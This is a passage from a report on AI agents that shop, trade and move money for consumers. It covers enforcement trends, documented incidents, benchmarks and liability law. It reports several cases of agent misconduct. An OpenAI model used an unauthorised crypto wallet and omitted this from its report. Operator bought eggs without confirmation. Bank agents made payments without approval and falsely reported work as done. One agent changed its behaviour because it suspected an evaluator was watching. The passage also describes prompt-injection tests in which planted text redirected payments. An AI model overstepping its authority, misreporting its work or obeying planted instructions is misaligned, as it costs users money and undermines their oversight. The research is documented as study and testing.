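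In about 98 percent of the Australian reports that involved financial loss, by contrast, companies had compensated all affected customers or intended to. The median time to remediate was 16 days, down from 24 a year earlier, according to Professional Planner. By June 30, 2024, companies had paid about A$92 million, or 32 percent of the losses in that year's reports. Some of those breaches had been reported only days before, so the final share should be higher.

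The cases also differ in who found the problem. Customer complaints revealed 28 percent of the Australian breaches that caused financial loss, while companies found 58 percent through internal sources. Customers were the first to notice the problem in four of the seven cases above in which the first observer is known.

Self-reporting has its own bias, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. According to ifa's *ASIC steps up breach reporting focus with even deeper insights*, an ASIC review concluded that companies were very slow to repay customers because they had failed to identify breaches promptly. For 2023–24, 21 companies filed 62 percent of the reports. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often companies fail. Companies filed 11,838 in the year to June 2026, but ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) warns that a high count may reflect better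 detection.

The figures also cover much more than automated payments. Home loans and car insurance were the most common products, and payment systems accounted for only 0.7 percent of the 2023–24 reports. The figures are most useful as evidence against the impression that companies usually refuse to pay, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate for savings apps or autopay.

Another weakness of enforcement cases as evidence about causes is that they include few companies that had the same fault but harmed nobody. Many services, for example, may keep customers' bank details longer than they need to without ever sending a mistaken debit. The cases therefore show that each pattern can lead to harm, but not how much it raises the risk.

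### Federal enforcement since 2025

The US record now has far fewer new cases. The CFPB has started one enforcement case under the priorities it adopted in 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 1, 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Historically, it started between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau also dismissed or withdrew 57 percent of its enforcement cases and closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations. Its staff shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026.

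The bureau's own numbers are similar. The CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback* counts 19 public actions that it dismissed or withdrew from and 22 in which it ended or changed an order or issued a no-action letter. Eric Halperin, the bureau's former enforcement head, said in WTOP's *Trump’s CFPB Has Dropped More Than 20 Cases* (2025) that before 2025 the bureau had dropped only one pending action and had never terminated a settlement.

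The CFPB told GAO it made the changes to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its legal authority. In its 2025 review, it said it would concentrate on fraud with "identifiable victims with material and measurable consumer damages". That policy could still cover a case like ACI's, but it is a poor fit for harm that is hard to measure or small for each person, such as a $35 overdraft fee, which might not count as material.

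Part of the decline began earlier, as public enforcement by federal banking regulators fell steadily over the past decade under both parties, according to Campbell (2026), *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*. But one new case is well below the number the CFPB brought in even its quietest previous year.

A drop in examinations matters most for silent errors, which customers rarely report. The SEC's case against Betterment began after a routine examination. The CFPB, by contrast, closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, 76 percent of the total, according to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025).

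Complaints could fill some of the gap, but the public can see less of them. The bureau sent no consumer complaints on to companies from February 11 to 27, 2025, after telling the contractor that ran the database that it was ending the contract. Employees were under orders to stop work and discovered the problem only in March, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the Federal Reserve OIG, the bureau's inspector general. In June 2026, about 17,100 complaints were waiting to be routed by hand, about 3,800 of them for more than 30 days.

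The bureau has since said it will stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their problems, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Without these descriptions, a researcher can count complaints about a savings app but may not be able to tell whether a complaint is about an overdraft or a forgotten password. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau has also removed supervisory reports from its website.

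The SEC, the FTC, state authorities and private lawyers can still bring cases. But a lack of federal actions over AI agents would be weak evidence of how well the agents work, so judging them also requires looking at experiments, lawsuits and companies' incident reports.

### Six expectations about AI agents

If these patterns come from standing authority itself, rather than from the practices of savings apps or payday lenders, they should also appear when AI agents handle money. A prediction about unannounced changes would be hard to refute, because companies update AI models so often that nearly any failure would follow an update. The other six patterns lead to predictions that evidence could refute.

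1. At least one widely used agent will buy something or transfer money without asking, although its maker advertises that it always asks first. Independent tests in which the leading agents keep every such promise would refute this.

2. Users will discover unwanted payments much sooner than omissions, such as a subscription the agent failed to cancel or a cheaper offer it passed over. In documented cases, the median time to detection will be under a week for unwanted payments and over three months for omissions. Similar medians would count against it.

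3. Most thefts by prompt injection (planted text that redirects an agent) will depend on access that the user's task did not require. The expectation fails if most of them would have worked against an agent limited to the right shop, account and amount.

4. Agents will sometimes pay twice after an unclear error message, as Enova's employees did. A fixed rule in the payment system will prevent more of these duplicates than an instruction to the agent. A controlled comparison in which the instruction works just as well would refute the second claim, and one with no duplicates at all would refute the first.

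5. Given the same request and the same shops, an agent whose operator earns commission will choose the products that pay it more often than an agent whose operator does not. Paired tests that find no difference would be evidence against this.

6. Users will recover less than half as large a share of their losses from cryptocurrency and other final payments as from card payments. Comparable recovery rates would show that companies' willingness to pay matters more than whether a payment can be reversed.

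## How AI agents have handled people's money so far

By late 2026, AI agents could shop with stored cards, trade in some brokerage accounts and log in to banks with a customer's password. Documented losses to consumers are few, and most are small or poorly sourced. Controlled tests provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. In one, three of the newest models handled 79 of 80 payment tasks correctly, while others of the same generation repeatedly paid dishonest sellers.

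### What agents can do with money

Companies now sell agents that browse and buy for consumers, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of whether shops' websites give agents enough information. But in March 2026, the company behind one large assistant scaled back the checkout inside its chat window and sent buyers to the merchant's own checkout. Card networks now have rules for purchases made by agents, and the brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect agents that trade. Bank customers can give an agent access without a special product by sharing their username and password.

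People are more willing to let agents shop than to let them pay. In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74 percent said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. These answers don't measure how many people already use such agents or how much the agents spend, and reliable public figures on actual use are scarce.

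### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The best-documented unwanted purchase by an agent was a small grocery order. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it an address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator bought the eggs and had them delivered to his door. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the price as $31.43 and notes that OpenAI had said Operator would ask users to confirm before buying anything.

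OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Operator had skipped confirmation in cases other than Fowler's. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

Operator treated a request to find eggs as a request to buy them, and the confirmation step meant to catch such misunderstandings did not happen. Operator needed Fowler's logins to see prices, but the logins also let it place an order, which made the error expensive.

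In the same column, Fowler wrote that Operator helped with a Comcast bill by avoiding the company's pricing tricks. An agent that can deal with a confusing website may save its user more than $31, so one bad purchase doesn't show that Operator was a bad deal overall.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reported in October that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Some of the agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The most serious claims came from people Mills did not name:

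| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Outside agents are operating in customers' accounts | Anonymous sources |
| Some agents seem to act beyond their instructions, and some contact call centres | Anonymous sources |
| Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents | Anonymous sources |
| Customers should not give anyone their username and password | A Chase spokesperson |
| Morgan Stanley has not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" | A Morgan Stanley spokesperson |

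Mills generally used "unauthorized" to describe an agent that the bank had not approved, though the customer usually had. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that in many cases customers had simply given their login to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

Morgan Stanley's statement is compatible with much of the article, because an agent that logs in with its user's password and does what the user asked is not rogue in the usual sense. The bank could have seen many such agents and still been truthful. But the statement is evidence against the more alarming claim, at least at that bank.

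It is hard for a bank to establish that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the bank can see a login and a transfer but not the conversation in which the customer told the agent what to do. The bank may mistake a transfer the customer wanted for one the agent made independently, or miss a mistaken transfer because it looks ordinary. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent at all. Panelists at a payments conference discussed the same problem with shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mills reported no count of affected accounts and no sum of money lost.

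### Few documented losses in 2026

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, describes a much larger loss than Fowler's. The owner ran a personal AI agent using the OpenClaw software and kept it away from money for weeks, then gave it a Twitter account, access to several online services and a wallet containing $50,000. The agent lost $450,000, and the owner said that neither an exploit nor a prompt injection had caused the loss. Because the loss was nine times the original sum, the wallet must have gained value first, and the owner might not have been able to withdraw all of that gain. The account is first-hand, but the owner was deliberately experimenting.

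Other stories have weaker support. Sujith, in *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, calls the purchase "confirmed" but identifies the source only as a Reddit developer forum, which is not enough to establish that anyone paid $8,000.

OpenAI disclosed a better-documented incident in October 2026, although no consumer lost money. On June 26, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free tokens, it used someone else's funded wallet without permission, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The tokens had little real-world value. The model, part of the GPT-5.6 family, questioned the ethics of using the wallet before using it, according to Wright (2026), in *AI Agent Hacked Into Crypto Wallet and Stole Funds, OpenAI Says*.

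Nobody had given that model authority over the wallet, so the case differs from Fowler's. It is relevant to consumers because the model left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*. A person who relied on the model's report would not have known about the payment.

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The warning is a forecast, not a record of losses, and it comes from companies that may have to pay for disputed purchases.

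Cases are scarce, possibly because few people let agents pay unsupervised, shops quietly refund unwanted orders, or users don't notice when an agent chooses badly. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers know what the agent should have done.

### Choosing products in a simulated shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four and required it to choose one. They randomly varied the products' prices, ratings and positions to measure how much each affected the choice.

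In one test, AI agents chose between products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1 percent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o missed it about 25 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, a newer model, still failed in about 9 percent of trials with small price differences. Larger discounts led to far fewer mistakes. A shopper might not care about missing a 1 percent discount once, but an agent that buys groceries every week would repeat the error.

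The agents' choices depended too much on where products appeared on the page. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how position affected a product's odds of being chosen. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row multiplied the odds by about 2.8, and being in the first column instead of the last multiplied them by about 3.1. These estimates imply that, among eight otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37 percent of the time and the bottom-right one about 4 percent, whereas an unbiased agent would choose each 12.5 percent of the time. Telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, and it remained when they received the products as a plain data list instead of a web page.

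Sellers could also gain sales by rewriting product descriptions. The researchers had an AI system revise the description of one product using data on its competitors' sales. In a quarter of the experiments, a single revision significantly increased the product's share of purchases. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model made the purchases.

The setup was simpler than real shopping. The agents could not open product pages, and most trials told them only to find something suitable for a typical person. A user who specified a brand or budget would have had fewer problems, since the latest models tested followed such instructions almost without error.

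### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University let shopping agents deal with agents representing restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of this simulated market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each shopping agent had to find a business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

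The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the order's average price if it met every requirement, and at zero if it missed any. If a meal normally costs $10, a suitable one bought for $9 scores $20 − $9 = $11. A $9 meal from a restaurant without the requested parking scores −$9, which is worse than buying nothing.

All the models chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never chose the third. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and about 4 percent with GPT-4o.

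A user would have trouble noticing either problem. The meal arrives, the price looks normal, and the receipt doesn't show the better offer that came a few seconds later. It was similarly hard for Betterment's clients to notice when its software failed to harvest their losses.

The researchers also had businesses use fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected by any of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

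The customers and businesses were synthetic, and neither side could learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, an agent might avoid a restaurant that had cheated it before, but dishonest businesses would also learn which tricks worked.

### Paying twice for the same data

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 recent models with tiny amounts of real money. The agents used the stablecoin USDC to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Each model had 80 payment tasks, each with its own budget, and had to submit an expense report at the end. Some sellers raised the price above the listed one, delivered the wrong data, or asked the agent to pay again for something it had already bought.

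The agents failed 175 of the 960 payment runs, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases, although they could have checked their own purchase history. They accepted prices above the listed ones less often, in 60 of 343 cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task, each model had already bought 12 items for $0.001 apiece when a seller demanded another $0.001 for a company filing they had already paid for. Sonnet paid again and spent $0.013 in total. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022.

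Opus passed this task and Sonnet failed, although Sonnet spent less. This scoring makes sense as a test of whether an agent respects its user's authority, because an agent that pays again whenever a seller asks could lose much more than a tenth of a cent. But the number of errors is a poor measure of the size of the losses. A user might sensibly prefer an agent that sometimes makes a trivial duplicate payment to one that spends more to avoid it.

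Chen and colleagues report one benchmark run per model and task, so a repeat might change some results. They work for BlockRun, which operates the service through which the models ran and so has a commercial interest in agent payments.

### Acting before approval

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models as bank employees instead of shoppers: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Each model attempted each of 50 tasks eight times, across two simulated banks, for 1,600 attempts in total. No model completed more than 55 percent of either the one-message tasks or the longer ones, in which a simulated colleague answered questions and approved payments.

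In one task, agents had to refund a customer for returned goods after deducting two fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they charged the fees twice, typically by subtracting them from the refund and then collecting them again as separate charges. This left the customer $344.20 short. Each step was reasonable by itself, as were the Wealthfront trades that together cancelled a tax benefit.

Nine of the longer tasks required approval before certain payments. The agents made such payments in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those attempts the payment did not match an approval. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no prior approval. In the other 10, it paid more or less than the approved amount. Grok had no such failures in 67 attempts. In one case, Gemini had authority to transfer only $43,650 and read that a revised request was still pending, but it transferred $51,800.

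An agent can also lack permission to move money even when its arithmetic is correct. In another task, a customer sold a truck and wanted some of the proceeds left in an account for payroll, but did not say how much. In one attempt, Grok asked for the amount and was told $6,000. In another, it noted that the file contained no amount, put the entire remaining $10,105.91 in the account, and offered to change it later.

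In that second attempt, the agent also told the customer that the bank's claim on the truck "has been released", when it had only asked a colleague to release it. Agents failed the check on how they described the truck's title status in 10 of the 32 attempts at this task. Chen and colleagues found related problems. In ten runs, the main failure was an incorrect expense report, and in a few others, an agent recorded a failed delivery as received.

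False reports are a new problem for consumers. Older software usually failed without any message, or with an automatic email that described what the program had done. An agent writes its own account of its work, and the user may check nothing else. Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel a $50 gym membership, and the agent sends a request, then reports that the membership is cancelled. If the gym ignores the request, the report gives the user a reason to stop watching for the charge.

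Rupawalla concluded that agents should not yet handle financial work unsupervised. The results support this for the tasks tested, but they are a poor guide to error rates in consumer apps. The tasks were long and had strict requirements, so an agent could fail because it lost a note in a file. Models also helped write the tasks, play the colleague and grade the results. In development runs, some agents suspected they were being tested, and in one attempt Gemini split a $204 credit in two because it thought an evaluator wanted two transactions. Agents might behave differently when they believe the money is real.

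### Prompt injection and other attacks

A shopping agent has to read text written by strangers, including product descriptions, reviews and messages from sellers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that text. The agent may follow them and use its user's permission for the attacker's purposes.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, includes digitally signed records of what the user is buying and how much they are paying. The signatures protect those records from later changes but don't protect the decisions that came before, according to Aviv (2026) in *Beyond the Mandate*. If planted text leads an agent to choose an overpriced product, the signed record will accurately show the wrong choice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection against a shopping agent built on an earlier version of the protocol.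 Aviv wrote that the newer version fixes some known problems but adds features that needed a new analysis. Aviv's demonstrations covered eight high-risk threats and used a test system because no complete public deployment was available.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of recent models. Participants in a public contest talked directly to a payment agent and tried to make it send money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. At the three levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials, or about one in 550.

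When a simple program checked each transfer against the rules before it went through, there were no forbidden transfers in 69,297 trials. More than 25,000 permitted payments still went through.

An attacker who knew the successful methods would do much better than the average of one in 550, since two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden transfers. But only 73 of the 2,809 attacks tested succeeded against any model, and only one succeeded against five. The contestants had also written nearly all of the attacks for a particular agent during one week in March 2026, and had no chance to adapt them to the newer models.

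The checking program enforced only the rules it had, so it could detect a forbidden recipient but not a bad purchase from a permitted one. Uchibeke's company sells authorization tools of this kind, so an independent repeat would be useful, though the company has published the data and the scoring code.

### The seven failure patterns in AI agents

Two of the seven patterns have clearly appeared in AI agents that consumers use. The other five remain open:

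| Pattern | Status in AI agents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Promise stronger than the software | Has appeared | Operator bought eggs without the confirmation OpenAI had promised |
| Unmonitored situation | Cannot yet be judged | Outsiders rarely know what agent companies check |
| Unchecked or unannounced change | Cannot yet be judged | A model update changed purchases in an experiment, with no known harm to customers |
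| Authority wider or longer than the task | Has appeared | Operator could buy when it only needed to see prices; bank customers share full passwords |
| No stopping point | Cannot yet be judged | Agents paid twice in tests, but because a seller asked, not after a failed payment |
| Design that favours the operator | Cannot yet be judged | The experiments did not compare agents with and without commissions |
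| Slow or refused remediation | Cannot yet be judged | Too few confirmed losses |

The evidence on unannounced changes is suggestive. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, which substantially shifted purchases between products. Someone using a shopping agent built on that model could have started receiving different brands without changing any setting. The change would meet the test for the pattern only if it harmed customers, which nobody measured.

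Most of the open questions are more about companies than models. An experiment can show that an agent paid twice, but not whether the company behind it would have noticed or how soon it would have refunded the money. For Digit and Betterment, regulators with the power to demand internal records provided that information.

Three kinds of failure don't fit the older patterns well. Agents misread instructions, as Operator did. They report unfinished work as complete. Sellers can also influence them through ordinary-looking text, which would not affect a program that collects $50 on the first of each month. All three failures arise because agents work with language, which also makes them useful.

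### What newer models do better

Newer models make fewer of some errors. In the simulated shop, failures to follow simple instructions declined steadily with each generation. Manipulation that worked on GPT-4o in 2025 had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues' 26 tasks with dishonest sellers also show improvement between two versions of one model, from 20 passes for Claude Fable 5.1 to 25 for Fable 5.2:

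| Model | Tasks with dishonest sellers passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 |

Recently released models can still do poorly, as the bottom of the table shows. Price may help explain the gap. On the benchmark's separate research questions, Fable 5.2 cost about $2.20 per question, compared with 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna. A company offering a cheap or free shopping agent would have a reason to use the cheaper model, and its customers might not know which model was spending their money.

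It is also unclear whether every bias has declined. The bias toward first offers was as strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as in the older GPT-4o, and both chose the first offer every time under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues' experiment predates the models now in use by about a year, so the newest ones may do better.

Agents can catch some errors that older software would have missed. In the truck sale, the simulated bank manager first said that $48,000 had arrived, but the signed bill of sale included a $1,450 credit that reduced the payment to $46,550. In 23 of 32 attempts, the agents found the lower figure and used it to divide the money correctly. A conventional payment program would have needed someone to enter the right amount.

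The same ability could have helped Digit's customers. An agent that reads email could find an insurer's notice of a quarterly premium and leave enough money in the account to cover it. But the user would have to give the agent access to their email, which is more access than a savings app needs to move $20 and would expose the agent to more text from strangers.

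## Who pays when an AI agent errs, and what limits can be set

If an AI agent spends more than its user allowed, US rules probably leave the user with the loss, because the user gave it access to the money. Regulators wrote those rules with relatives and co-workers in mind and have not yet explained how they apply to software. A spending limit enforced by a bank or card issuer can prevent a dispute over who pays by blocking the excessive payment.

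### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Regulation E limits how much a bank customer can lose to unauthorized transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, there is no limit on later losses that a report would have prevented. The bank has to prove that the customer authorized a disputed payment, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, does not reduce the customer's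 protection, as the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain.

However, the definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" an access device, which can be a card, a code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion lasts until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the customer is "fully liable" when, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. If someone lends a sister a debit card to withdraw $100 and she withdraws $500, the bank owes nothing.

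The exclusion does not cover access obtained by fraud or robbery. The CFPB says that if a hacker steals account details that a customer shared with a company, the hacker's transfers are unauthorized. So a customer who gives a password to an honest agent company is still protected against hackers, but probably not against the company's own mistakes.

### An agent told to spend $200 that spends $900

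Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a desk chair for no more than $200, and it buys one for $900.

If the agent paid from the customer's bank account, the exclusion applies because the customer gave it the debit card number or login, even if it had no actual authority to spend $900. The chair is probably also a benefit to the customer, which would defeat the claim by itself. The customer bears the full $900 unless the shop takes the chair back.

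For credit cards, Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is the authority someone seems to have because of the cardholder's behavior, and whether it exists depends on state law. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder whose relative or co-worker overspends is again liable until the cardholder notifies the card issuer. The cardholder therefore also bears the $900 charge at first.

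A cardholder has other ways to recover the money. They can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If the shop won't resolve a problem, they can also raise any claim they have against the shop against the card issuer, up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase. Someone who had already paid $600 of the $900 could withhold at most $300. These rights help more if the chair arrives broken than if the shop delivered exactly the chair the agent ordered.

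| What happened | Bank debit | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the $200 limit | Customer probably pays | Customer probably pays |
| The customer had already told the bank to refuse the agent's payments | Bank pays most or all, unless the customer keeps the chair | Issuer pays most or all, unless the customer keeps the chair |
| A hacker stole the card details from the agent company and spent $900 | Bank pays most or all, if the customer reports it in time | Issuer pays most or all |
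| The shop never sent the chair | Regulation E gives no refund, though card-network rules may | Customer can dispute the charge |
| Planted text made the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a stronger argument for the customer |

The last row depends on a difference in wording between two commentaries. Regulation E's commentary protects customers when a criminal obtained the access device through fraud. In a prompt injection, the criminal never has the card or password, because the customer's own agent makes the payment. The credit card commentary also covers a criminal who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which better describes planted text.

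### Whether banks could end up paying more

The law firm Goodwin considers the dispute between a customer and a bank "largely settled". *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, which Goodwin published in June 2026, states that users who give their credentials to a person or an AI are responsible for what follows, unless they have notified the bank or the bank has breached its own security procedures.

Lande (2026), a lawyer at another firm, warned banks of the opposite in *New Reg E Liability*, writing that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability". Lande imagined an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with its user's debit card. The user might argue that the purchase was unauthorized, that it was an "incorrect" transfer (a separate kind of error under Regulation E), or that the agent's maker had tricked them into sharing the card number by implying that the agent would never buy such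 a large quantity of anything.

The first argument conflicts with the exclusion for shared access. The second is weak if the bank moved exactly the amount requested. The third could succeed against a dishonest agent company, but not over an ordinary mistake, which is not fraud.

It probably wouldn't help a customer to also argue that an AI agent is not a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, the customer started the transfer. If the company operating the agent started it, the customer furnished access to that company. Either way, the transfer falls outside the definition of unauthorized.

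Liability may differ when a bank supplies the agent. Under the commentary to Regulation E, customers aren't liable for erroneous transfers by a bank's employees, and a mistake by the bank's own software looks more like an employee's error than one by a relative whom the customer let use the account. Some agent companies could have similar duties, because the regulation treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Such a company must investigate errors that customers report.

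The Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium in late 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Its paper describes shared access as a "trap" that could shift full liability to consumers, but calls the exclusion's application to AI agents unclear "at best". The paper wrongly states that the exclusion does not apply if the customer benefited from the payment; under the rule's text, a benefit counts against the customer.

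Banks' costs could rise even if they rarely owe refunds for overspending, because they would still have to investigate complaints and pay for thefts through hacked or fake agents. Some customers would also deny having shared a password, and banks may be unable to tell an agent's login from the customer's own.

A user can instead bring a claim against the company behind the agent. Goodwin thinks these claims are the real legal risk, because their outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. But many online services require arbitration and prohibit class actions, and few people would bring a case by themselves to recover $700. Participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would manage to pursue a claim.

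### Regulators, lawmakers and courts in 2026

Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. That month, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

A bank cannot use such a statement to take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which voids any agreement that waives them. Wells Fargo would therefore still have to refund a customer whose details a hacker stole from an agent company. For an agent that merely overspends, the statement adds little to the existing exclusion. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are now examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair.

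Congress has discussed the subject but has not settled it. At a House hearing in June, Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, asked what happens when an agent makes an unauthorized payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, answered that regulators and Congress should consider the question carefully (Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Lawmakers discussed AI agents again in early September (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026).

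Courts may first have to decide how far existing consumer protection law extends. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over this question.

The Consumer Bankers Association expected no quick change in federal law and suggested that the industry write its own rules, as card networks did decades ago. Symposium participants proposed stronger measures. One was for states to license AI companies and require bonds to cover consumers' losses. Such bonds would have helped in a case like Synapse's, where the company had no money left to repay anyone, but these licences can cost a company $1 million and take two years to obtain nationwide. Another was a ban on kickbacks, modelled on real estate law, to stop shops from secretly paying an agent's maker for sales.

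### Refund first, argue later

British and European customers who pay by direct debit have stronger rights. As with the $50 gym payment, the company collects the money from the customer's account. Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, the bank must give a full and immediate refund if it or the company gets the amount or date wrong, and there is no deadline for claiming. The bank then recovers the money from the company, and a customer who was not entitled to the refund must return it.

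Customers in the EU can reclaim a direct debit in euros within eight weeks without giving a reason, even if they authorized it. For debits they never authorized, they have 13 months. A Digit customer with the eight-week right could have reclaimed the $20 savings transfer without proving that it caused the overdraft, but might not have recovered the bank's fee.

The company collecting the payments bears most of the cost. It may have to return money for a service the customer has already used, then decide whether to pursue the debt. Suppose a gym has 10,000 members who pay $50 a month, and 1 percent of them dishonestly reclaim two payments each. The gym loses $10,000. It could sue each of them, but few businesses would go to court over $100. Banks therefore vet the companies they allow to collect direct debits, and some require a deposit, which makes it harder for small or new firms to collect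 payments this way.

Refunds without questions could invite abuse, a concern that US credit card disputes also raise. Goodwin warns that customers may present buyer's remorse as a delivery problem, since someone who dislikes what an agent chose has a reason to claim that the shop got the order wrong. The shop usually loses the money, and it can lose the ability to take cards if it has too many disputes. The counterargument is that somebody has to go without the money while the facts are unclear, and a gym can usually wait more easily than a customer with $30 in the bank.

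Neither right would help the person with the $900 chair much, because an agent usually pays by card or sends the money itself. The EU's Payment Services Directive (2015) allows refunds of some card payments that are higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. But this applies only if the customer authorized the payment without knowing the exact amount, and an agent that clicks "Pay $900" has approved an exact amount.

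Password sharing is also risky in Europe. Banks there must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and a customer can lose at most €50, or £35 in the UK. But a grossly negligent customer can lose the full amount, and a bank could argue that giving a password to unapproved software was grossly negligent.

Neither the UK nor the EU has settled who pays for an agent's mistake. Chargeflow's November 2026 summary lists a UK Treasury consultation on agentic payments. The EU's AI Act does not set refund rights or treat shopping agents as high-risk, though some duties to tell people they are dealing with AI already apply to these agents.

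### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood opened its brokerage and credit card services to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026. An agent can trade only in a separate account, using money the customer has put there. For shopping, it gets its own virtual card number with a spending limit that only the customer can change. According to Robinhood (2026), customers receive a notification of every trade, can require approval for each purchase, and can disconnect the agent or delete the card at any time.

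A customer with $20,000 at Robinhood might put $1,000 into a separate agentic account. If the agent buys only ordinary shares, without borrowing, it can lose at most that $1,000. According to Finder, agents could trade only shares at first but can now also place options and cryptocurrency orders. Some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so the separate account reliably caps losses only on simpler trades.

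The separation limits the agent's trading but not its access to information. A connected agent can read the balances, holdings, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. An attacker who took control of the agent could learn about the other $19,000 but not trade with it.

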